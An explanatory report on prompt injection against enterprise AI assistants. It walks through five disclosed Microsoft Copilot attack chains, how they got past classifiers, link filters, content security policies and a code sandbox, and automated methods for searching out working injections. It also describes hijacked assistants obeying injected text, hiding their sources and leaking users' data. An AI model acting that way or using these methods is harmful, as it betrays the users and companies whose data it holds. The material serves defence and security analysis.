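# Defending enterprise AI assistants against AI-driven attacks, and why blocking known attack patterns is not enough

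## How an enterprise assistant can be made to work for an attacker

An enterprise assistant is an AI system built on a language model that can read a company's data and often take actions in its systems. One of the best known is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. An employee can ask it to summarise an email thread, find a contract or draft a reply. According to a Microsoft support page, its answers draw on the emails, files, chats and meetings the employee already works with, the public web, and anything the employee attaches.

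Some of the text an enterprise assistant reads comes from strangers, and the language model can mistake it for instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the organisation that set the assistant up). The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, and nobody has found a complete fix since. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages carrying hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for people.

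### What happens to a request

Suppose someone in purchasing asks the assistant what suppliers have said about delivery dates this week. The model has never seen this week's email, so the software around it first searches for messages and documents that look relevant, a step called retrieval. According to Microsoft's training site, retrieval in Copilot is part of "grounding" and covers only material that the employee already has permission to open. That rule keeps one employee out of another's files, but it doesn't restrict who wrote the material, so retrieval can return an email from an unknown sender as well as one from the finance director.

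The software then combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the employee's question and the retrieved passages into one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with. The model continues the sequence one token at a time. Often the continuation is an answer, which Copilot's software puts through security, compliance and privacy checks before the employee sees it.

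The model's output may also be a tool call, which asks other software to do something, such as send an email or query a database. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), says AI agents rely on this loop. One question can therefore lead to many rounds, any of which can bring in more text from outside.

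A test on the assistant of the digital bank bunq followed this path. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe sending a customer two cents by bank transfer, with instructions for the model in the payment's description field. With no further action from the attacker, the assistant retrieved the description when the customer later asked for recent transactions, and it could then show the customer a convincing phishing message in the bank's own app. This is a proof of concept reported by the company that ran the test, Blue41, which sells security for AI agents. It still shows that an attack can arrive through an ordinary payment description, a field that few designers of banking apps would expect to contain instructions for a model.

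### Why the model has no dependable boundary between orders and documents

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) explains that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker with no access to the application can still steer it by placing text where the application is likely to retrieve it. NIST attributes this weakness to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets anyone who controls some of the data insert an instruction.

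Modern models receive text with role tags that label each passage as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others. Developers can also put delimiters around a document and tell the model not to obey any instructions inside them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

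In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside several models to find out why models don't reliably follow role tags. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words never changed, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the model. The researchers then gave four models text that real users had written, but labelled it as tool output. The classifier put the chance that this was user text at 76 to 88%, when it should have been near zero if the tags determined the result. In one model, changing the tag from user to tool lowered the figure only from 99.7% to 87.6%, so the tag had some effect, but the style of the writing had far more.

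Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is stronger. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They varied the text around the command across 212 templates but kept the command the same, so its wording cannot explain differences in success. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (here, the share of attempts in which the agent sent the file) was 2% in the group where the command registered least as the user's own words, and 70% in the group where it registered most.

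In a further experiment, standard injections mostly failed against six OpenAI models from 2025, with success rates of 0 to 2% for all but one of them. When the researchers added forged reasoning, written to resemble the notes a model makes for itself while working on a problem, the rates rose to between 56 and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had resisted the standard attacks by recognising them, and had not learned to track where a piece of text came from. That conclusion is broad, given that the classifiers ran on only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and newer or larger ones may behave differently. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is what one would expect if the conclusion is right, and it means that a model can score well against old attacks and still have very little protection against a new one.

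### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Security staff who are new to prompt injection tend to compare it to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Willison named prompt injection after this attack, and NIST calls the two flaws similar.

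Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection describes the cause fairly well, but it misleads people who assume the same fix will work. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison dangerous for this reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance with empty slots, and the visitor's input can only fill a slot. The database engine cannot interpret that input as a command, whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

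A language model does not distinguish instructions from data. Inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to prefer the real instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

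Another difference is that a database can store a customer's name without the name affecting anything else, while a model is given a supplier's email so that the email will affect its output. Microsoft (2025) makes the same point about any text an assistant reads. If the supplier writes that the delivery has moved to Thursday, the assistant's summary should change. If the supplier asks for all future orders to go to a new address, some users would want the assistant to act on the request and others would be horrified, and no rule of grammar distinguishes this request from the delivery update.

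The NCSC statement, as David C words it, is a judgement about current models. Researchers are working on firmer separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists proposals such as blocks of text that a model can read but not obey, and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, the hard part is making such labels change what the model does. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, still described the problem as unsolved at the level of architecture.

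David C instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and so advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what an attacker can do with them. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. He also notes that SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on SQL, and that better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most of their software, without an equivalent of the parameterised query to protect them.

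### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant, such as text meant to displace the instructions a shop gave its customer-service assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material the assistant will read for somebody else, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring assistant to approve it, so that the candidate in effect sets the score. The hidden line might be white text on a white background, but Microsoft notes that a plain text file can also carry an injection, as can images and audio if the model accepts them.

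A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to get a model to produce something its rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker and, if the attempt succeeds, gets what they asked for. Sources define the term differently. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, written for Microsoft, treats "jailbreak" as another name for a direct attack, while NIST treats it as one kind of direct attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, wants to keep jailbreaks and prompt injection separate because developers who confuse them decide that the whole subject is about chatbots embarrassing their makers, and ignore it.

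A jailbreak targets the limits on what the model may produce, while a direct injection targets the operator's instructions. The two overlap when those instructions contain the limits. In an indirect injection the user is the victim, and this is usually more serious for a company. If the assistant works with each employee's own permissions, a dishonest employee who types in an injection mostly reaches files they could already open, but an outsider who gets one into that employee's inbox gains access they never had.

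Some cases fall between the categories. Microsoft found 31 companies, across 14 industries, putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives the prompt as the user's own request, but the user didn't write it, and for security purposes who wrote the text matters more than how it reached the assistant.

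### Three conditions for stealing data

A successful injection does not necessarily cause harm. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together create a risk of data theft: the assistant has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside.

Suppose Priya's assistant can search her mailbox and send email. A stranger emails her about printer toner and hides an instruction in the message telling the assistant to look up the date of the office party and send it to the stranger's address. Priya then asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. If the injection succeeds, the model makes one tool call to search for the date and another to email it to the stranger. Leaking the date of a party is harmless, but the same sequence would work for a password reset link.

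Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. If the assistant handles only mail from colleagues, the toner message never reaches the model. If it cannot read the rest of the mailbox, it cannot find the date, and if it can write only to approved addresses, the date stays in the company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body, recommends such restrictions for a similar inbox example, but acknowledges that they make the assistant less useful. An assistant limited to colleagues' mail, for instance, cannot help with messages from anyone outside the company.

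Exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read, is the condition people most easily overlook, because an assistant can do it without sending a message. Microsoft describes an assistant's answer that includes an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to that server without anyone clicking. A link in the answer does the same if the user follows it. Even whether a tool ran can leak a single bit to someone who can observe it.

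The three conditions are a rule of thumb, and Fogel warned in Poireault's report that research has already shown attacks working with only two of them. They also cover only data theft, and a hijacked assistant can do harm without leaking any private data. It might send phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's real account if it can send mail inside the company, or run the attacker's commands if it has permission to run commands.

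### Three roles for AI in an attack

In the attacks described so far, the AI is the target. The assistant reads text from an attacker, who then gains the use of its access. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) discusses an attack of this kind, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker can write the email for such an attack by hand, without using AI.

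AI can also write the injected text. In the forged-reasoning experiment by Ye and colleagues, a second language model wrote forgeries that imitated the style of the model under attack, and they needed no human editing. A defender who relies on a list of known attack phrasings then has to keep updating it as a model generates new ones.

Finally, AI can be the hacker, looking for ordinary flaws in the software around the model. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security start-up CodeWall, describes how the company's AI agent got into McKinsey's internal assistant through a SQL injection, without having to fool the assistant's model.

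The Frontier Model Forum's definition of agent security excludes attackers who use agents for hacking. A company protecting an assistant has to defend against these attackers as well as those who manipulate the assistant itself, and the two threats need different defenses. Making a model more resistant to injected instructions doesn't protect a database that answers requests from anyone on the internet, and the assistant could still follow instructions hidden in an email after the company closes off that database.

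## Five disclosures in Microsoft's Copilot, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft offers several assistants under the name Copilot, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the enterprise product, while Copilot Personal is for consumers using their own accounts. Between June 2025 and December 2026, two research teams published five attacks on these products. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, while Reprompt and CoSnitch worked against Copilot Personal.

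In all five disclosures, an attacker's text made Copilot collect private data and send it to an outside server. Microsoft fixed each flaw after researchers reported it, but within months someone had found another. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes other Copilot flaws that Microsoft has since patched, including one that let an attacker plant instructions in the assistant's memory.

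### EchoLeak: one email and a row of safeguards

Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, built a working version of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker sends an employee one email, from any address, with instructions for the model in it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. This is a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

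The attacker cannot know what the employee will ask, so the email has to match many possible questions. In the finders' own account of EchoLeak, Itay Ravia (2025) explains that retrieval systems often cut a long message into chunks and compare the meaning of each chunk with the question. The researchers therefore wrote one very long email with sections on staff onboarding, leave and other office subjects, and repeated the instructions in every section. They did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but the email came up for questions on various topics.

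Once the model had read the email, the attacker could access anything else in the model's context, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. The attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive item, and so did not need to know what data the company kept.

Microsoft had several safeguards that should have stopped this. One was a classifier that checked incoming text for prompt injection before the model saw it. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Such instructions are hard to tell apart from ordinary office email, which is full of requests, and Ravia notes that there are few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

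Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, their case study of the attack, that Copilot could not send email on its own. To get the stolen data out, the researchers who staged the attack had Copilot write it into the address of a link in its answer. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but it looked for only one way of writing them. Markdown, the simple web text notation Copilot uses to format its answers, allows several, and the filter missed links that put the address on a separate line.

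At this stage the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link. To remove that step, the researchers replaced the link with an image, which the browser loads automatically. The same gap in the filter let the image's address through.

The browser still enforced a content security policy, a list set by the website of the addresses from which a page may load things. The attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list, but more than two dozen other addresses were, nearly all of them Microsoft's. The researchers searched among these for a service that would fetch an outside page on request. One in SharePoint did, but only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the secret inside the address.

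Copilot normally shows which sources an answer draws on, but this also failed because the email contained an instruction not to mention it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Ravia argues that defenders should detect such an attack by looking for untrusted text that refers to trusted data, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company should not direct the model to the company's other documents, however it is worded. Checking for such references is more promising than checking for suspicious phrasing, though Ravia had a commercial reason to favour this approach, since Aim was offering a product built on it.

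Microsoft began fixing the flaw in spring 2025 and finished in May. It made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's context in some situations, and began removing images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming mail. They worked only from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their list of changes may be incomplete. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

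EchoLeak was only partly new. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model hides private data in a link. The new part was getting through a widely used product's defences without the victim having to click, as the earlier attacks he describes required.

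### Why EchoLeak scores both 9.3 and 7.5

News reports usually give EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10, but some listings show 7.5. Both are official scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw and a formula turns the answers into a number. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both sets of answers. Microsoft's answers produce 9.3, and those from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, produce 7.5.

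Both assessors say that the attack works over a network, is not difficult, needs no account and no action by the user, and can expose a great deal of confidential data. They disagree on whether the harm spreads beyond the faulty component, which CVSS calls scope, and on whether the attacker can alter data as well as read it. Microsoft says the harm does spread and rates the potential for alteration "low", while the NVD says the harm does not spread and the attacker cannot alter data. In the CVSS formula, the change in scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the "low" rating for alteration accounts for the rest of the difference.

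Microsoft's answer on scope seems the better fit, since a flaw in Copilot exposed mail and files that other services store. Microsoft also gave the flaw the higher score, even though it had the most reason to play it down. Whichever answer is right, the answers that the two assessors share are more useful for deciding how urgently to act than the gap between their total scores.

In the same record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none" and says that an attacker could automate the attack. CISA made that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after publication, so it is little evidence about anything that came to light later.

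### Three attacks that began with a link

The next three disclosures came from Varonis, a data security company, and each described an attack that needed one click. Reprompt, published in January 2026, delivered the attacker's instructions the same way as the "Summarize with AI" buttons. A link to Microsoft's own site opened Copilot Personal with the instructions already filled in, and Copilot ran them at once.

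The link contained only the first command. All the later commands came from the attacker's server, so inspecting the link would not have revealed what the attacker was after, according to Varonis's own text in Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers took the target's name and location, along with details of events mentioned in past conversations. Copilot had a guard against such leaks, but it failed when the attacker made the same request twice, according to Breached.Company (2026), a site that covers security incidents.

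According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, about five months later. Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product, so it did not give attackers access to a company's SharePoint. It still matters to employers whose staff use Copilot Personal on work computers, because the security software companies install on those machines did not detect the attack.

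SearchLeak, published on 15 June 2026, used the same entry point to attack Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's email, meetings and files. A link could fill in the search box, and Copilot treated the text as instructions as well as a query. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the team was surprised this worked despite the additional guardrails an enterprise product is supposed to have. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in the consumer assistant in January but did not fix SearchLeak until early June, so the first fix evidently did not carry over to the enterprise product.

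In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email in the address of an image. Many services put login codes in subject lines, and the one that Varonis showed arriving at the attacker's server was a security code. With other instructions, the attacker could have asked for anything the victim had permission to open, such as salary files or acquisition plans.

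Microsoft's software was meant to make such images harmless by wrapping the finished answer in a marker that makes the browser show it as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, and the software added the marker only at the end, after the browser had already tried to load the image. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address to search for similar ones. Bing fetched the attacker's address, which contained the secret.

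Programmers have known both of these web flaws for years. One is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf, and Varonis says this class of flaw is more than a decade old. The injected prompt gave the attacker a way to reach both flaws. Varonis argues that the attack needed all three parts. Without the injection, no image would appear in the answer; without the timing fault, the browser would show the image as text; and without Bing, the policy would block it. A defender could therefore have broken this chain by repairing any one part.

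The way out through Bing was also foreseeable. Ravia's account of EchoLeak, published a year earlier, included a list of allowed addresses that contained both Bing and the Teams service his team had used. He described searching the list for any service that would relay a request. A defender could have checked the remaining entries the same way, and Varonis now recommends this kind of review.

Sources also disagree about SearchLeak's severity. Varonis says that Microsoft rated it critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium) because the victim has to click, while the NVD gave it 7.5 after judging that the user did not have to act. Varonis's own description supports Microsoft's view that a click is needed. Microsoft assigns its severity labels separately from CVSS scores, so "critical"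 and 6.5 can both be correct. Microsoft again made the fix on its side, and Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* confirms that administrators did not need to do anything.

CoSnitch, a flaw in Copilot Personal, followed in August 2026. One crafted link started a query in the victim's signed-in session. Copilot could then reach the email, calendar and cloud storage that the victim had connected, and contact an outside address. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) refers to data leaving "enterprises", but Copilot Personal is a consumer product, and an article from the United Nations University treats the flaw as a consumer problem.

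The researchers found the weakness by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked a certain action, until its explanations gave them the steps to get around the block. Varonis calls this "meta-hacking". It suggests that an assistant that can describe its own restrictions in detail is a liability, although the restriction would have been weak even without those explanations.

In the second part of CoSnitch, malicious web content could plant instructions in the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations, though this did not steal data directly. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* warns that ending the victim's sessions, a standard response to a compromised account, did not necessarily remove those instructions. Microsoft patched CoSnitch before Varonis published its findings.

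### ReLeak: the email again, with three ways out

On 3 December 2026 the team that discovered EchoLeak announced three zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot in its own post, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team came from Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025, and now works as Cato AI Labs. All three chains start as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. Copilot could read whatever the employee was allowed to open, and Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the chains.

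In one chain, Copilot put the data in an image address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing carried the request to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this with SearchLeak, which used a similar channel but needed a click. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June, and Cato submitted its three reports between 29 July and 20 August. The June fix did not stop data in Copilot's answers from leaving through Bing.

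Another chain leaked data through Microsoft's servers, without involving the employee's browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and the injected instructions made it save one with confidential data embedded in a link. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file in OneDrive or SharePoint in the background, they contacted the address in the link. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A safeguard that examines only what appears in the chat window would have missed it.

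The remaining chain went through Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run small Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic goes in or out of the sandbox. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data straight to their own server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and scored it 8.6, up from an initial 7.4. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw extended to them.

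Microsoft fixed the interpreter flaw on 17 September, the generated-file flaw on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The interpreter fix came between four and seven weeks after Cato's report, and the other two took roughly three months or somewhat more. All three chains depended on Copilot obeying the same sort of email, so a change that stopped it from doing so would have ended all three at once. The separate dates suggest that Microsoft instead blocked each route individually. For two months after the first fix, an email could still get data out by the other two routes.

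Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the verdict of Cato's researchers that a year after EchoLeak "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and benefits if customers agree, but the facts behind the complaint do not depend on its opinion, since Microsoft accepted the reports and issued three patches. The verdict may be unfair in treating the 2025 and 2026 products as the same. Faisal describes Copilot's newer abilities to write files and run code, which Microsoft chose to add, as additional ways for data to leave, so Microsoft had more to defend in 2026 than in 2025.

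Microsoft replied in its advisory that customers do not need to take any action. Cato said at publication that it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. The subheading of Faisal's article attributes Cato's statement to Microsoft, but the article's text and Antipov both attribute it to Cato.

### Did the patches work?

One can read this history as a success. In each case researchers reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time the details became public. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, a fix protects every customer at once, whereas software installed on customers' machines stays vulnerable until each owner updates it. Nobody has shown that an attack chain still worked in its original form after Microsoft patched it. No one has named a victim either. The public accounts of Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch describe Varonis's own demonstrations,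 and the researchers who found EchoLeak and ReLeak knew of no affected customers.

Two teams made all five disclosures, so the total reflects how hard those teams looked and does not by itself count against Microsoft. A rival assistant with no published flaws may only have been studied less.

But the lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these attacks leave a victim little to notice. EchoLeak's email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, SearchLeak's link led to a genuine Microsoft address that anti-phishing tools would treat as safe, and ReLeak could send data out after the employee had finished the conversation. Microsoft is in the best position to know whether customers were affected, because most of the stolen data would have passed through its servers. Its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers therefore deserves more weight than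 a researcher's remark that none had come forward, although customers cannot independently check Microsoft's statement.

Microsoft took about four months to patch EchoLeak and five to patch Reprompt after researchers reported them, and each flaw had existed for an unknown period before that. Until each patch, safety depended on no criminal finding the same attack. That was a reasonable bet when finding such an attack chain took a skilled team weeks, but that bet is getting riskier. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, and an attacker can do the same.

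The best test of the optimistic reading is whether each repair left attackers with fewer options. If so, the enterprise product should have become harder to attack over time, with zero-click attacks disappearing first. SearchLeak fits that expectation because it needed a click. ReLeak doesn't, because it again used an unread email and had three working ways to send data out, while EchoLeak's published zero-click chain relied on one. ReLeak's use of Bing also shows that a repair can leave a very similar route open.

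Microsoft was right to issue the patches, which stopped the attacks they were written for. But they give customers little reason to expect that the next malicious email will fail. Ravia wrote that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or employee caution could have prevented EchoLeak. A company cannot repair Copilot, but it can restrict how much Copilot is able to read, which limits the loss from a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

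| Part of the attack | What recurred | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Copilot followed an outsider's text in all five | An email in EchoLeak and ReLeak; a link in Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch |
| What the victim did | Nobody had to approve the transfer of data | Normal use of Copilot was enough for the email attacks; the link attacks needed one click |
| What Copilot could read | Data available to the signed-in user | Company mail and files in Microsoft 365 Copilot; chat history or connected accounts in Copilot Personal |
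| Way out | Automatic image loading in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak; Bing as a relay in the last two | ReLeak added generated files and the code interpreter |
| Safeguard that failed | Injection defences in EchoLeak and ReLeak; lists of allowed addresses in EchoLeak and SearchLeak | A link filter in EchoLeak; a leak guard in Reprompt; late clean-up of answers in SearchLeak; a block that Copilot explained in CoSnitch; sandbox isolation in ReLeak |
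| Microsoft's repair | A fix in place by the time the details came out | About four months for EchoLeak, five for Reprompt, and from four weeks to three and a half months for ReLeak |
| Known victims | None | No change |

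## How attackers use AI to find an attack that works

The simplest way to attack an assistant is to reuse a text that has worked before. Leading models now resist most of these static attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed texts in public benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. An adaptive attack is harder to stop because the attacker revises it to get past the particular defence it faces. People can do this by hand, as the researchers behind EchoLeak did when they tried one route after another past Microsoft's safeguards. Language models can do it too, making hundreds of attempts with little human effort.

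### How the search loop works

In an automated search, the attacker uses a language model to write a candidate text. The target, which is the assistant under attack or a copy of it, reads that text where an outsider's words would normally arrive, such as in the body of an email. A scorer rates how close the target came to doing what the attacker wanted. The attacker's model uses the score and the target's response to write a new version, and the cycle repeats until an attempt succeeds or the attacker runs out of queries.

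A useful score gives partial credit for near misses. If it recorded only success or failure, all failed attempts would score the same, and the attacker model would have little information about how to improve. Suppose the goal is to make Priya's assistant email a file to a stranger. If the assistant ignores the first version of the attack, that version gets the lowest score. If the second version leads the assistant to find the file and ask Priya whether to send it, that version scores higher, and the attacker model can keep what helped and try to stop the assistant from asking.

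In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used another language model to score each attempt from 1 to 10. Their search began with three starting points. Each round, it generated three variations on each attempt and kept at most the eight best, for up to five rounds. The scorer never missed a real success, but only 29% of the attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5 that it rated as successes actually worked. The search still found working attacks, and Hofer and colleagues think a more accurate scorer could make it considerably more effective.

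Defenders have used such loops since at least January 2025, when Google was running them against its own defences, including a version of the same branching search, as Willison described.

### What the attacker needs access to

Gradient search needs the most access. The attacker must have the target model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and most people can get these only for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Software uses the weights to calculate which changes to a text would make the desired response more likely, swaps in a new token and repeats. GCG, the version Hofer and colleagues tested, surrounds the attacker's request with 30 extra tokens and adjusts them over 800 steps. Most of the added text looks like gibberish. The calculation added little in a test on a small model, where attacks using randomly chosen replacement tokens succeeded in about 33% of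 trials, compared with about 25% for standard GCG.

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by trial and error, rewarding it when an injection works. The attacker needs to know only whether each attempt succeeded, so the method also works on models that a company keeps on its own servers. Kurakin and colleagues recount that a 2025 system called RL-Hammer used this method to get injections past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were among the best models of the time. Its attacks carried over reasonably well from one model to another. But attacks found this way tend to resemble each other, which should make them easier to recognise once a defender has seen a few. GPT-Red, a 2026 system, uses the same kind of training to make the target model more resistant.

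Language-model search needs about as little access as reinforcement learning, and no training. The attacker gives an existing model the goal and the target's responses. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, one such search took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on a high-end graphics processor. Searching for a single text meant to work on many different tasks took 2.4 hours with a language model and almost 22 with GCG.

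| Method | What the attacker needs | What the search produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | The target model's weights | A request surrounded by mostly meaningless tokens | Seldom works on other families of models |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to submit attempts and learn whether each one worked | Text from a specially trained attacker model | Attacks tend to resemble each other |
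| Language-model search | A way to submit attempts and see the responses | Readable text that can pass for ordinary content | Depends on a capable attacker model, which may refuse |

Anyone who can practise on a copy of the assistant can use either of the last two methods. Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses of all kinds, so a criminal could subscribe, send emails to their own mailbox and watch what the assistant does with them. A law firm's private assistant is harder to practise on, since an outsider who emails it may never learn why an attempt failed. That attacker could develop the attack text on a similar model and hope it also works on the firm's assistant.

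Hofer and colleagues took injections found by gradient search that had succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tried them unchanged on other models. The injections worked in 22 to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models. They worked in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while one version reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that builds its assistant on an open-weight model therefore gives attackers something close to a copy to practice on, even if nobody outside the company can query the assistant itself.

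### Larger models resist better, up to a point

For their main experiments, published in June 2026, Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings and Slack messages. They paired ordinary user tasks with attacker goals to make 80 test cases. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending an email or moving money. They ran four separate searches for each case and tried each resulting injection six times.

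Language-model search succeeded in about 45% of trials against Qwen3-4B, and gradient search in about 24%. Against GPT-5, language-model search succeeded in only about 5%. One reason was that GPT-5 often asked for more details before acting, even when the injection told it not to ask questions. Checking with the user stops attacks that depend on nobody noticing.

A persistent attacker could succeed more often than the 5% figure suggests. In 30% of the test cases, at least one of the four searches produced an attack that worked against GPT-5. That result came from a search for one all-purpose text, which the attacker writes without knowing what the user will ask. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant is in much the same position. However, the all-purpose text never worked against GPT-5 on the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the search.

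The success rate of the all-purpose texts depended heavily on which model wrote them. Those written by GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of trials, while those written by GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7%. Attacker models also sometimes refused to write attacks, and a few wrote an injection that openly warned the target not to trust it. The researchers roughly halved such problems, partly by presenting the task as a security assessment, so refusals are not much of an obstacle.

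The two models were also vulnerable to different kinds of text. Qwen3-4B often obeyed injections that claimed authority, such as a fake system alert, sometimes on the first attempt. GPT-5 largely ignored these but was vulnerable to texts that fitted the user's task. One looked like a normal bill with the attacker's account details in the payment section. GPT-5 noted that the account number was unusual and asked for confirmation, but still included the details in its plan. Another text presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. A filter that looks for commanding language would find little to flag in either text.

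GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models resist injections better. Attacker models have also improved, so it is more useful to compare current models on both sides.

### Sixteen agents sharing notes

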